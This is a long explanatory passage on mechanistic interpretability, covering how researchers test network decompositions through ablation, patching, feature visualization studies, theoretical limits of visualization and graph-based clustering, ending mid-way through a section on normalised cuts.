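# How researchers test whether a decomposition of a neural network into sub-networks is real

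## Sub-networks, features and what it means for a decomposition to be real

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to explain how a trained neural network turns its inputs into its outputs. Large networks contain billions of adjustable numbers, too many to study at once, so researchers usually start by dividing a network into smaller parts, which is called a decomposition. They then describe what each part does, for example that a group of neurons detects cars or that a pathway identifies which of two people received a gift. Such a description may not be true of the network, so researchers have devised several kinds of test for it. Passing one test can establish much less than passing another.

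Ordinary training does not guarantee that a network has good parts. It adjusts the network's numbers until the network makes few errors, without rewarding an arrangement that a person could take apart. Hod, Filan and colleagues (2021) note in *Quantifying Local Specialization in Deep Neural Networks* that image networks generally connect all the filters in one layer to all the filters in the next. Anyone who proposes a part therefore has to show that it is more than a convenient grouping.

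### A small network

Consider a network that scores pictures as cats or cars. To keep the arithmetic short, its input is four numbers instead of pixels: the amounts of fur, whiskers, wheels and headlights. Four neurons, or units, called A, B, C and D, sit between the input and the output. Each connection multiplies the value it carries by a number called its weight. Each unit adds up its weighted inputs and outputs the total, or zero if the total is negative. Fur feeds A, whiskers feed B, wheels feed C and headlights feed D, each with a weight of 1, and every other weight into these units is zero. The cat score is A + B and the car score is C + D.

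A picture of a cat might have a value of 3 for fur, 2 for whiskers and 0 for everything else. The units then output 3, 2, 0 and 0, and the cat score is 5. These outputs are the units' activations, and the list (3, 2, 0, 0) is the layer's representation of the picture.

Real networks have the same kinds of parts, but more of them. In convolutional networks, which process images, researchers usually count a channel as one unit. A channel is a small pattern detector that the network applies at every position in the image. Language models contain attention heads, which move information between positions in the text, and MLP blocks, which are layers of ordinary neurons.

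A feature is a property of the input that the network encodes, such as the presence of fur. In the small network, fur has its own unit, while the broader feature "animal" is a direction in the space of activations, along which A and B rise together. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, considered three definitions of a feature: any function of the input, any property that people can understand, and any property for which a sufficiently large network would reliably have a dedicated neuron. They used the third, though they conceded that it is slightly circular. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, add that researchers use the word both for the neuron or direction that carries the information (the "vehicle") and for the outside property that it represents (the "content"). Because of this double use, researchers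 can mistake evidence that a direction exists for evidence that it represents fur.

A network can also encode more features than it has units, which is called superposition. For example, two units whose activations can be negative could encode fur as (1, 0), wheels as (−0.5, 0.87) and leaves as (−0.5, −0.87), three directions spaced evenly around a circle. The reading for a feature is the sum of the two activations, each multiplied by the corresponding number in that feature's direction. A picture with only fur gives a reading of 1 for fur and −0.5 for each of the others, and setting negative readings to zero removes these errors. If fur and wheels occur together, however, the reading for each is only 0.5. The scheme works as long as the features rarely occur together.

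Elhage and colleagues showed that training can produce this arrangement. They trained small networks to store five features in two dimensions. When the features occurred often, the networks kept the two most important and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 80 per cent of the time, the networks stored four of them as two opposed pairs, and at 90 per cent they stored all five as a pentagon. Superposition makes it hard to sort units into groups, because a unit that carries three features does not belong to a single group.

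Researchers now disagree about how much large networks rely on superposition. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Cammarata counted a neuron's positive and negative activations as separate "poles" and estimated that roughly 90 per cent of the poles in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main job. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (2026), Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron added two unrelated concepts to a model's output at once in about 1 per cent or fewer of the cases they sampled. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026), Arora, Wu and colleagues report that neurons are as sparse a basis as sparse autoencoders, which are second models trained to rewrite activations as sums of a few learned features.

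In a November reply, *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) counted the neurons that 23 open models must keep active on each token (a word or piece of a word) to leave their predictions almost unchanged. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell with model size, from 37.9 to 21.5 per cent, but the largest model needed about twenty times as many neurons as the smallest. These findings are compatible, because a neuron may have one clear job and still be one of a great many that a single prediction requires. Legible neurons alone would therefore not provide a small number of legible parts.

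### Three ways to divide a network

A partition places every unit in exactly one group. In the small network, the obvious partition is {A, B} and {C, D}. *Clusterability in Neural Networks* (2021) describes a structural version, in which neurons connect strongly within their group and weakly to neurons outside it. A group should be called a module only if it also does one job with little dependence on the other groups, which can't be determined from the wiring alone.

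A circuit is a subset of a network's components and connections that researchers hypothesise carries out one behaviour. Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, treat the network as a graph whose nodes are operations and whose edges carry one operation's output to the next. A circuit is a piece of this graph that connects input to output, and its complement contains all the remaining edges. The cat circuit runs from fur through A, and from whiskers through B, to the cat score. Two circuits may share components, unlike the groups of a partition, and much of a network may belong to no circuit anyone has described.

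Parameter components divide the weights instead of the units. Take two units that feed two later units, with weight 3 on the straight connections and weight 1 on the crossing ones. These weights are the sum of two simpler components, one with 2 on every connection and one with 1 on the straight connections and −1 on the crossing ones. If the input activations are (1, 1), the full weights give (4, 4). The first component alone also gives (4, 4), while the second gives (0, 0) and could be removed without changing the output. For the input (1, −1), the second component alone gives the full output of (2, −2), and the first gives (0, 0). Both components use all four units, so dividing the units into groups could not separate them. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) splits the weights of a small language model in a similar way.

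Each kind of part has its own methods of search:

- Graph clustering treats neurons as points, links them according to their weights or the correlation of their activations, and cuts the graph where the links are weak (spectral clustering is the usual algorithm).
- A learned mask attaches an adjustable number between 0 and 1 to each unit or weight, and training pushes as many of these numbers as possible to 0 while one behaviour survives.
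- Pruning by patching replaces activations with those from another input and discards the components or connections whose replacement makes little difference.
- Weight decomposition trains a set of components that add up to the original weights, so that each input needs only a few of them.

These methods serve two different aims, which the essay *Subsets and quotients in interpretability* compares to reading one chapter of a book and reading a summary of all of it. A circuit is like the chapter because it describes part of the network's behavior exactly and leaves the rest open. For example, "the cat score is fur plus whiskers" predicts that score exactly but doesn't cover cars. A partition is like the summary because it describes all of the network's behavior loosely. "One half handles animals and the other half vehicles" covers every picture but predicts only which score will be higher.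 Mathematically, a circuit restricts the network's function to some of its inputs, while a partition keeps all the inputs and merges outputs that differ only in detail.

One explanation can achieve both aims. The essay's example is a small network that does modular addition. Researchers explained nearly everything the network does, so their detailed account was also a global one. For large models, the choice of test depends on the aim. It would be unfair to reject a rough map of a whole network because it doesn't reproduce exact outputs. If a circuit has been tested only on certain inputs, it would be rash to assume that it explains how the network handles others.

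### Removing and replacing parts

Most of the tests intervene on the network. Ablation, or lesioning, removes a part's contribution to see what changes, and the result depends on what replaces it. In the earlier cat picture example, A = 3, B = 2 and the cat score is 5.

- Zero ablation sets A to 0, and the score falls to 2.
- Mean ablation sets A to its average over many pictures. If that average is 1, the score falls to 3.
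- Resample ablation sets A to the value it took on another picture, drawn at random. If that value is 0.5, the score falls to 2.5, and the researcher repeats the draw and averages the results.
- Patching also copies an activation from another input, but the researcher chooses the input. A teddy bear with fur 3 and no whiskers gives B = 0, and copying that value into the cat run lowers the score to 3.

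Replacing activations with zero is the simplest method and the hardest to justify. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, observe that zero has no special meaning as an activation and that a network may never have produced it in normal use, so the damage may come from the unusual value. Mean and resample ablation keep the network closer to its usual activations, but according to *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024), they delete only the information that varies across the chosen inputs. For example, if every picture in the comparison set contains fur, replacing A with its mean preserves the information that fur is present.

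Mean and resample ablation can also give different results. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) explains that mean ablation inserts an average activation, while resample ablation averages the effects of many activations. Suppose A is 0 on half of all pictures and 4 on the other half, and a later unit outputs A − 2, or zero if that is negative. The mean of A is 2, a value that no picture produces, so mean ablation makes the later unit output 0. Resample ablation makes it output 0 half the time and 2 half the time, an average of 1.

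Patching gives finer control, because the two inputs can differ in only one respect. Heimersheim and Nanda use the prompts "The Colosseum is in" and "The Louvre is in". Copying activations from one run to the other locates the components that handle the landmark, but misses those that handle English grammar, which both prompts share. Similarly, in the teddy bear example, patching A changes nothing because both pictures have fur 3, even though A supplies most of the cat score. A null result in a patching experiment may therefore mean only that the two inputs did not differ in what the component handles.

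The direction of copying also matters. Copying a part's activation from an altered input into the normal run tests whether the part is necessary to maintain the behaviour, while copying it from the normal run into the altered one tests whether the part is sufficient to restore the behaviour. Suppose a later unit takes input from two parts, A and B. If it needs both, corrupting either one breaks the behaviour, but restoring only one does not bring it back. If either is enough, restoring one brings the behaviour back, but corrupting only one does no harm. Testing in only one direction can therefore miss parts of the mechanism.

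### Four claims in the word "real"

When researchers call a decomposition real, they may be making any of four claims.

*The grouping beats chance.* Removing A and B from the small network lowers the cat picture's score by 5 points. Removing two units at random lowers it by 2.5 points on average, so this pair matters more than an arbitrary one. The comparison is needed because interpretation methods can find structure where there is none. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) recalls a 2009 study in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people, and found "significant" brain activity using the standard analysis of the day. The paper cites similar results in AI, where several popular methods produce plausible explanations of networks with random, untrained weights.

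*Each part has its own job.* Removing {A, B} should harm cat scores but not car scores. Hod and colleagues describe an ideal case in which every sub-task is necessary to the overall task, only one group carries out each sub-task, and that group does nothing else.

*The part suffices for the behaviour.* When researchers replace everything outside the part, the output should stay close to that of the full network. They call this match faithfulness. Sufficiency is easy to achieve if the part can be any size, because the whole network suffices for everything it does.

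*The part is the mechanism the network uses.* The intact network should produce the behaviour through this part, in the way the description states.

Evidence for one claim does not establish the next. Suppose the small network has another unit, P, that measures the picture's brightness and multiplies both the cat score and the car score. Zeroing P reduces the cat score to zero, which zeroing any other single unit cannot do, so P affects the cat score far more than a randomly chosen unit would. But zeroing P also reduces the car score to zero, so it would be a mistake to call P a cat detector.

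Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, found the same pattern in five language models of 2 to 4 billion parameters. They tested six tasks, including addition and multiple-choice science questions. For each task, they scored every attention head and MLP block on 1,000 prompts, using a fast approximation to patching. They defined the task's circuit as the components that ranked in the top tenth on at least half of the prompts. Zeroing a circuit generally hurt its task more than zeroing a random set of components of the same size and make-up, although the difference was small for Boolean logic.

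Li and Subramani then zeroed the circuits of the other tasks. Zeroing a task's own circuit lowered its accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points more than zeroing another task's circuit did on average, or 5.4 points more with a second scoring method. The circuits consisted largely of the same components. In Llama-3.2-3B, 17 components belonged to all six circuits, and 14 of those were MLP blocks. The circuits beat chance but were not specific to their tasks. When Li and Subramani built circuits from individual neurons instead, the gap widened to 29.4 and 26.8 points under the two scoring methods, but the neurons that recurred across prompts made up only about 4 per cent of a typical prompt's circuit. Such a circuit is specific to its task but describes little of how the model handles any one example.

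A circuit can also do better than random subnetworks without being sufficient for the task. Shi and colleagues tested four circuits that earlier researchers had found in trained language models. All four did far better than random subnetworks, but none passed a strict test of whether the circuit and the full model perform the task equally well.

A circuit can be sufficient to reproduce a behaviour without being the mechanism the network uses. Suppose unit M normally supplies the answer and a backup unit K makes up any shortfall. The output is then M plus any amount by which K exceeds M. If M and K are both 5, the output is 5 and K contributes nothing. If M is removed, K supplies the full 5. A circuit that contains K but not M therefore reproduces the behaviour perfectly, although the intact network gets its answer from M. Language models contain such backups, though they are usually imperfect.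 Heimersheim and Nanda cite a finding that backups compensate for about 70 per cent of the lost contribution, so removing an important component makes it look less than a third as important as it is.

Philosophers have questioned whether "the mechanism" names one thing. Williams and colleagues argue that a network, like an organism, may have correct descriptions at several levels, and that researchers should judge a decomposition by how well it supports causal understanding, prediction and intervention. Bushnaq and colleagues, who look for a network's own mechanisms, grant in a footnote that one must first accept that such mechanisms exist outside toy networks. If several descriptions can be correct, a decomposition need not be unique. The circuit built on K is still wrong, because it gives a false account of where the intact network's answer comes from at any level of description.

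### What a wrong decomposition costs

People use these descriptions to edit models. An engineer who wants to remove a fact or a habit from a model needs to know which weights to change and what else those weights do. Li and Subramani warn that editing methods which rewrite particular weight matrices may disturb other behaviours if the same matrices support many tasks. They cite Hase and colleagues, who found that locating a fact with causal tests did not straightforwardly show where to edit it. Li and Subramani's warning applies less directly to interventions on single directions in activation space, which leave the rest of a component unchanged. According to Bushnaq and colleagues, even a good decomposition of activations is hard to turn into a precise change to the weights, because it replaces the network's computation with functions of a different form.

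An auditor runs the opposite risk of declaring something absent because it is no longer where the decomposition located it. In the network with the backup, an auditor who believes that M is the only source of the answer will check that M is inactive and conclude that the network can no longer produce the answer, while K still produces it. Real models pose a similar problem. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) examined models that developers had trained to "unlearn" hazardous knowledge about cybersecurity. Most of the unlearning methods they tested appeared to hide the knowledge rather than remove it.

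## What pictures of image-model units can and cannot show

Researchers have often labelled units in image models by looking at feature visualizations, which are images synthesised to activate one unit as strongly as possible. If the image shows wheels and windows, they call the unit a car detector. In *Don't trust your eyes*, Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024) write that such images underpin many of the field's intuitions about how networks work inside. Researchers disagree about how much these images show about a unit's behaviour on ordinary photographs.

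### Making the picture

Training holds the images fixed and adjusts the weights. Feature visualization holds the weights fixed and adjusts the image.

Gradient ascent changes an image step by step to increase a unit's output. For example, a unit might read two pixels, each between 0 and 1, and output twice the first minus the second. Raising the first pixel increases the output at a rate of 2, and raising the second lowers it at a rate of 1, so the gradient is (2, −1). For a grey image, (0.5, 0.5), the output is 0.5. Adding a tenth of the gradient changes the image to (0.7, 0.4) and raises the output to 1. After four more steps the pixels reach their limits at (1, 0), and the output is 2, the highest this unit can produce. In a deep network the gradient changes as the image changes, so the program recomputes it at every step, and the program may stop at a peak that is not the highest one.

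In *Feature Visualization*, Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017) start from random noise and usually adjust the image to maximise the activation of a whole channel. Plain gradient ascent works poorly because it fills the image with fine, meaningless patterns that activate the unit strongly but do not occur in real life. These patterns seem closely related to adversarial examples, which are images altered, often imperceptibly, so that a network misclassifies them.

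The remedy is regularisation, which means adding a constraint that pushes the image towards a more natural structure. Researchers can penalise differences between neighbouring pixels or blur the image at each step, though this also suppresses genuine edges. They can also shift, rotate and rescale the image slightly before each step, so that only patterns that survive these small changes build up. A third option is to train a second model on real images and restrict the search to pictures that this model can generate. These pictures look the most like photographs, but it may be unclear which features came from the network under study and which from the second model.

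The settings used to make a picture of a unit affect what the viewer sees. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert made most of their own pictures with 2,560 optimization steps, shifts of up to 16 pixels, rotations of up to 5 degrees and changes of scale of up to 5 per cent. Geirhos and colleagues chose the number of steps by eye for six pictures in one figure, using from 6 to 512, and say there is no principled way to choose it.

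A single picture can also mislead by being incomplete. For one unit in *Feature Visualization*, the basic picture resembled the top of a dog's head, with both eyes. The researchers then synthesised several pictures at once and added a term to the objective that rewarded differences between them. Some of the new pictures had no eyes, which suggested that the unit responds mostly to the texture of fur. Photographs that activated the unit broadly supported this, and one showed a spoon with a texture and colour similar to dog fur. For another unit, the same technique produced pictures of cats, foxes and cars. Units like this, which respond to several unrelated things, are called polysemantic.

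### From pictures to circuits

The best-known use of these pictures is *Zoom In*, a study of InceptionV1, an image classifier trained on more than a million ImageNet photographs in 1,000 categories. In it, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) named individual units and then interpreted the weights between them as small algorithms.

One example is a car detector in a middle-to-late layer. Each unit in a convolutional network takes input from a small patch of the layer before it, and a connection from one channel to another is a grid of weights, one for each position in that patch. Window detectors at the top of the patch and wheel detectors at the bottom excite the car unit, so it responds when the parts of a car appear in roughly the right places.

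The curve detectors show how this works in more detail. InceptionV1 has a family of units that respond to curved lines, each at its own orientation. They take much of their input from simpler curve detectors in the layer before. Between an early and a later detector of the same orientation, Olah and colleagues found a 5-by-5 grid in which the positive weights themselves trace a curve. The later unit thus adds up evidence for short pieces of curve that lie along a longer one. Early detectors of the opposite orientation inhibit it along the same path. (The grids combine two successive steps of the network and ignore one point between them where negative values become zero.)

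Olah (2020) says in the talk *An Introduction to Circuits in CNNs* that researchers must understand the neurons correctly before they can understand the weights that connect them. Anyone can look up the exact weights into the car unit, but reading them as "windows above wheels" is an interpretation, and it is only as good as the evidence that the earlier units detect windows and wheels.

The car example also shows why naming units does not automatically divide a network into parts. In the next layer, InceptionV1 has no pure car detector, and the car feature is spread over a number of units that seem mainly to detect dogs. Olah and colleagues interpret this as superposition. Because these units detect both dogs and cars, they do not belong to any single group of a partition.

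### What else supported the labels

Feature visualization is only one of seven arguments that Olah and colleagues give for the curve detectors in InceptionV1, though critics sometimes treat the InceptionV1 work as if it rested on pictures alone. They also looked at the photographs that activate the units, tested the units on artificial curves, and rotated photographs to see whether one detector stopped responding as the next one started. The other three arguments are about the circuit. The incoming weights make sense as a way to detect curves, later units that detect circles and spirals use the output as expected, and a version with weights set by hand behaves similarly.

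The main difficulty with these pictures, which *Curve Detectors* (Cammarata, Goh and colleagues, 2020) raises, is that a unit's visualization may show only what activates it strongly. The unit might do something quite different at moderate activations, or respond weakly to a second kind of image that the visualization never shows. Viewers can miss this because they naturally assume that the unit's response falls as images look less like the visualization.

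To test whether a unit's response fades in the way its picture suggests, Cammarata labelled more than 800 image patches by hand, without seeing how strongly each activated the unit. The patches came from the unit's whole range of activation, and the labels were curve, imperfect curve, unrelated image, and curve in an opposing orientation. The four groups separated fairly cleanly by activation. This unit's response did fade as the picture suggests, with the strongest activations coming from good curves, weaker ones from curves that were too flat or slightly misaligned, and the most negative values from curves facing another way.

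The results were less clear for weak activations. The unit is active in only 11 per cent of cases, and usually weakly. Most of the images labelled as curves activated it weakly or not at all. *Curve Detectors* attributes this at least partly to labelling errors and the rarity of clear curves. It argues for a different measure, which multiplies each level of activation by how often it occurs. If a unit outputs 1 on ninety images and 30 on ten, the strong activations make up a tenth of the cases but 300 of the total output of 390. By this measure, curves and imperfect curves accounted for 55 per cent of the curve unit's output.

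The researchers attributed the remaining 45 per cent to noise and to subtle curves that the labeller had missed. They found many such curves by visualizing which earlier units had contributed to each activation. The explanation is reasonable, but those visualizations are made with the technique whose reliability is in question, so they are weaker evidence than the hand labels.

The artificial drawings do not have this problem. Some simple curves activated the unit up to 24 standard deviations above its average on the dataset. Angles activated it most when they most resembled a curve in its preferred orientation, and rounding the angles increased the activation. The drawings also exposed a weakness, since barely perceptible changes in orientation or curvature could shift the activation by several standard deviations.

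In *Curve Circuits* (2021), Cammarata, Goh and colleagues later built a small replica network by hand, using the algorithm they had read in the image model's weights. Its units approximated the model's own curve detectors over a range of radii and orientations. This is strong evidence that the algorithm is sufficient to detect curves like those they drew, and it does not depend on anyone's impression of a picture. But a comparison on drawn curves cannot show whether the model's own units also respond to something else.

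Few units have been studied this closely. *Curve Detectors* examines only one unit in some experiments because they took too much manual work to repeat. For more abstract units, such as dog-head detectors, Olah and colleagues concede that several of the techniques become laborious, and they describe visualizations together with photographs as "already quite a strong argument". *High-Low Frequency Detectors*, which concerns units that respond to fine detail on one side and smooth texture on the other, relies on visualizations even more. It argues that if these units were sensitive to other patterns, a varied set of visualizations would show signs of them. That inference holds for patterns that activate a unit very strongly, but not for those that activate it at half strength, because gradient ascent moves away from them.

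### How well people predict activations from the pictures

If a visualization explains a unit, someone who has seen it should be better at predicting what the unit will do. Researchers at Tübingen tested this in two studies of InceptionV1.

Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020), in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, showed participants reference images for a channel and asked which of two new photographs activated it strongly. In the main condition, the references were nine images that activated the channel most and nine that activated it least. Each participant saw synthetic references on some trials and photographs from ImageNet on others.

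In the first experiment, ten participants were right 82 per cent of the time with synthetic images and 92 per cent with photographs, where guessing would give 50 per cent. The gap was wider in a second experiment with 23 participants, who were right 72 per cent of the time with synthetic images and 91 per cent with photographs. Participants also did better with photographs when they saw just one reference image, at 73 per cent against about 65. Experts did no better than lay people. Participants did only slightly better on units picked for their clear visualizations than on units picked at random, so selective publication of attractive pictures does not seem to be the main problem.

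The test may favour photographs, because the new images were also photographs. Borowski and colleagues answer that an explanation should account for how units behave on natural inputs. A more serious limitation, which they acknowledge, is that they took the two test photographs from opposite ends of the channel's activation range. The scores are therefore close to an upper bound and don't show how well people would do with photographs that activate a channel moderately.

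Dog eyes nearly always appear with dog faces, so photographs may not reveal which of the two a unit responds to. *Feature Visualization* argues that synthetic images made by gradient ascent separate the causes of a unit's response from things that merely accompany them, because gradient ascent adds only what raises the activation.

Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021), in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, tested for this advantage. They took a photograph that strongly activated a unit and made two copies, each with a square patch covered up. They placed one patch where it reduced the activation most and the other where it reduced it least. Participants saw nine reference images and were asked to choose the copy that activated the unit more. If the references had shown them what causes the activation, they should have been able to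 tell which patch reduced it more.

The study tested 323 crowdworkers, each of whom saw only one type of reference, and two of the researchers served as an expert baseline.

| Reference images | Correct choices |
|---|---|
| None | 60% |
| Synthetic | 67–68% |
| Photographs, blurred photographs, or a mixture of photographs and synthetic images | 66–67% |

Synthetic images helped a little, but no more than the alternatives. People scored 60 per cent without any reference images, presumably because covering the main object in a photograph is often what matters. The pictures raised that score by seven or eight points.

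Both studies measure what people learn from a picture, which may be less than it contains. They are also several years old and cover one method on one network. But they tested what supporters of feature visualization had claimed, using units from a normally trained network, and found that the method's pictures helped people no more than photographs did.

### Comparing the paths of visualizations and photographs

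A visualization might mislead people because they misread it, or because the network processes it differently from a photograph. Geirhos and colleagues tested the second possibility without human participants. They reasoned that if a visualization explains how a network recognises cats, it should activate many of the same intermediate units as photographs of cats do.

The researchers used the last layer of Inception-V1, where each unit's correct label is known because the unit corresponds to a single ImageNet class. They picked ten classes at random and made ten visualizations of each. They then fed the network these visualizations and photographs of the same classes, leaving out photographs that it misclassified. At every layer, they recorded the activations and measured the similarity between pairs of images with Spearman's rank correlation, which ranks the activations within each image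 and compares the two rankings. The correlation is 1 if the order is identical and 0 if the two orders are unrelated.

Raw similarities are hard to interpret, because any two images have something in common and the amount varies from layer to layer. Geirhos and colleagues therefore placed each result on a scale with two reference points. Similarity between photographs of different classes counts as 0, and similarity between photographs of the same class counts as 1:

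normalised similarity = (visualization to photograph − different classes) ÷ (same class − different classes)

Suppose that at some layer the correlation is 0.50 between two cat photographs, 0.30 between a cat photograph and an aeroplane photograph, and 0.32 between a cat photograph and a cat visualization. The normalised similarity is (0.32 − 0.30) ÷ (0.50 − 0.30), or 0.1. At that layer, the visualization is only slightly more similar to a cat photograph than an aeroplane photograph is.

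The normalised similarity stayed near 0 through roughly the first two thirds of the network and rose only in the last third. Two other measures of similarity gave the same result. The mismatch is a problem because it extended past the earliest layers, where a visualization may reasonably differ from photographs in its colours and edges, into layers that earlier work had described as responding to complex patterns and parts of objects. The late rise is weak evidence that visualizations and photographs share a path through the network, since the visualizations were made to activate a particular unit at the end and could reach it by different routes.

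Visualizations may fail simply because they look unusual, as any unusual image would. To test this, Geirhos and colleagues repeated the comparison with two other collections of photographs. ImageNet-V2 has the same classes as ImageNet but is somewhat harder for standard models, and NINCO contains only objects outside the ImageNet classes. In both collections, photographs of the same class resembled each other far more than visualizations resembled ImageNet photographs, except in the last few layers. Either unfamiliarity is not the cause, or visualizations are much further from normal images than NINCO photographs are.

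Another objection is that even an accurate visualization can't be expected to score 1. Aeroplane photographs share sky as well as wings, so some of the similarity within a class comes from backgrounds, and a visualization that correctly showed only the wings would lose that part of the score. This might explain a score of 0.6, but it would hardly explain a score near 0 through most of the network.

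The check covers only class units at the end of one network, whereas the circuits work mostly named units in the middle. An image made for a curve detector passes through only a few layers before it reaches its target, and the last-layer result does not show that it takes the wrong route. Passing the check would not show that a unit's label is correct, either. Geirhos and colleagues give the example of a unit that responds to grass in a dataset where every cow stands on grass. A realistic visualization of a cow in a field would pass but suggest the wrong label.

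### What the extremes of a function reveal

A better visualization method might pass the check. Geirhos and colleagues also used proof, rather than experiment, to investigate whether any method based on finding extremes could be guaranteed to work.

They treat a unit as a function *f* that takes an image, with every pixel value between 0 and 1, and returns an activation between 0 and 1. They assume an ideal visualization that finds the true extremes. It supplies four things: the image with the highest activation (the argmax), the image with the lowest (the argmin), and the two activations. The user may apply any rule whatever to turn these into predictions for new images. The theorems concern three levels of success:

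- predicting the activation exactly;
- predicting it to within a chosen margin of error;
- predicting only whether it is closer to the maximum or to the minimum.

Two hypothetical units respond to the amount of fur in a picture, *x*, which ranges from 0 for no fur to 1 for nothing but fur. Unit 1 outputs 0.2*x* until *x* reaches 0.5, then its output rises steeply. Unit 2 outputs 1.8*x* until *x* reaches 0.5, then its output levels off.

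| Amount of fur | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unit 1 | 0 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.55 | 1 |
| Unit 2 | 0 | 0.45 | 0.90 | 0.95 | 1 |

Both units have their minimum of 0 at no fur and their maximum of 1 at all fur, so their visualizations are identical. On a picture that is half fur, however, unit 1 has an activation of 0.1 and unit 2 has an activation of 0.9. Someone who uses the visualizations to predict 0.5 will be wrong by 0.4 for both units, and any other prediction will be further off for one of them. They also can't tell whether the activation is closer to the maximum or the minimum. These functions are simple, since each takes only two ordinary units to compute and more fur always means more activation.

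The theorems generalise this example. A user who knows only a function's lowest and highest values can predict the halfway point between them and never be wrong by more than half the range. Geirhos and colleagues prove that for most kinds of function, no rule for predicting from the visualization does better in the worst case. This is because every function of these kinds has a counterpart with exactly the same visualization, and any rule must be wrong by at least half the range on one of the two.

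| Prior knowledge about the function | Exact value | Within a chosen margin | Closer to maximum or minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | No | No | No |
| It is a neural network, trained or not | No | No | No |
| It is made of straight pieces, or only ever rises or only ever falls | No | No | No |
| It is convex (bowl-shaped) | No | No | No |
| It cannot change faster than a known rate | No | No | Only if the rate is low |
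| It is linear, with two or more inputs | No | No | No |
| It is linear with one input, or constant | Yes | Yes | Yes |

"No" here means there is no guarantee, and some cases are better than others. Knowing that a function is convex could at best halve the worst-case error. A linear function of two inputs can often be worked out completely, but not always. Suppose one unit outputs 0.1 + 0.9 × fur − 0.1 × sky, and another outputs 0.9 + 0.1 × fur − 0.9 × sky. Both reach their maximum of 1 with fur and no sky, and their minimum of 0 with sky and no fur. But the first mostly detects fur and the second mostly detects the absence of sky, so on a picture with plenty of both, the first outputs 0.9 and the second 0.1.

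Geirhos and colleagues argue that the results extend from synthetic images to collections of the most strongly activating photographs, because two simple functions can share the same five or ten highest peaks and still differ everywhere else. The results do not rule out the method used in *Curve Detectors*, which sampled images from the whole range of activation. A few half-fur pictures, for example, would distinguish units 1 and 2.

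The theorems are consistent with the human studies, in which people chose the right photograph well above chance, because a person's guesses can suit a particular unit. People may assume that activation fades gradually as an image becomes less like the visualization, and this may be roughly true for many trained units. But the theorems imply that the same assumption would fail for other functions with the same visualizations, and people cannot tell from the picture alone which kind of unit they are looking at.

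### Pictures as a source of hypotheses

Defenders of feature visualization can reply that nobody should have expected a guarantee. *Feature Visualization* warned that the method would never give a completely satisfactory understanding alone and presented it as one of several tools. On this view, a picture suggests a hypothesis for other experiments to test. The theorems are about the worst case, and a typical trained unit may behave much better than that.

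This is a good answer to the theorems. Geirhos and colleagues accept that they do not know how often training produces units like their counterexamples, and that finding out would require solving large open problems in learning theory. They point out that the counterexamples are very simple functions, so there is no obvious reason why training would avoid them. The curve detector is some evidence that training may avoid them, because its response faded gradually. Preliminary evidence also hints that well-behaved units can be recognised. Across 84 units, people found a unit somewhat easier to interpret when the direction of gradient ascent changed less in its first few steps (a correlation of −0.36 between the size of the change and ease of interpretation). A second measure, the straightness of the whole path, showed no such relationship.

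The reply is less effective against the experiments, which used a normally trained network and made no worst-case assumptions. Even if pictures are only meant to suggest hypotheses, photographs could do the same job, and in the two human studies they did as well or better. Synthetic images can still suggest possibilities that a dataset may not contain, or separate features that always occur together in it. It makes sense to look at both kinds of image, as Geirhos and colleagues recommend, and to use visualizations for exploration but not for confirmation. The same researchers also showed that someone with access to a network can change its visualizations almost arbitrarily while preserving its behaviour on natural images, so an outside auditor has even less reason to rely on them.

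A more basic limitation of feature visualization is that it changes the input and leaves the network intact. If every unit in a group yields a car-like picture, the group may well be coherent, and researchers can score how coherent it looks and compare that score with those of random groups. But the pictures cannot show that the network needs the group to recognise cars, or that the group does nothing else. Testing those claims requires intervening on the network itself, which researchers have also done with vision transformers, a newer kind of image model.

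The car circuit has the same weakness. Suppose the unit labelled "window detector" actually responds to any dark rectangle with a bright edge. The weights into the car unit would be the same, but the circuit would respond to different objects from those its description implies. Olah and colleagues argue that claims about circuits can still be falsified, because someone who understands a circuit should be able to predict what will change when its weights are edited.

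## Comparing groups of neurons with random groups

Olah and colleagues assembled the car circuit by hand, one unit at a time. This method is too slow for a whole network, and it doesn't show how often an equally good group would arise by chance. Other researchers have used an algorithm to group neurons and compared the results with random groups.

### Turning a network into a graph

The algorithm works on a graph, which is a set of points joined by links of different strengths. In *Clusterability in Neural Networks*, Filan, Casper and colleagues make each neuron a point. The strength of the link between two neurons in adjacent layers is the absolute value of the weight between them, so a weight of −3 makes a stronger link than a weight of 2. In a convolutional network, each point is a channel, and the strength of the link between two channels is the sum of the absolute values in the grid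 of weights that connects them. Researchers can build this graph without running the network on any images.

Hod and colleagues also built graphs from activations. They ran each network on a set of images and recorded every neuron's value before negative values were set to zero. They then linked each pair of neurons, using the square of their Spearman correlation as the link's weight, so a correlation of 0.8 or −0.8 gives a weight of 0.64. Such a graph can link neurons that have no direct connection in the network.

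Both methods discard the sign, so a unit that excites the car detector and a unit that inhibits it can have equally strong links to it.

### Cutting the graph

A good partition keeps strong links inside groups and cuts only weak ones. The normalised cut, or n-cut, measures this. For each group, one divides the total strength of the links that leave the group by the group's volume, which is the sum of all the links at each of its neurons. The n-cut is the sum of these fractions:

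n-cut = sum over groups of (links leaving the group ÷ volume of the group)

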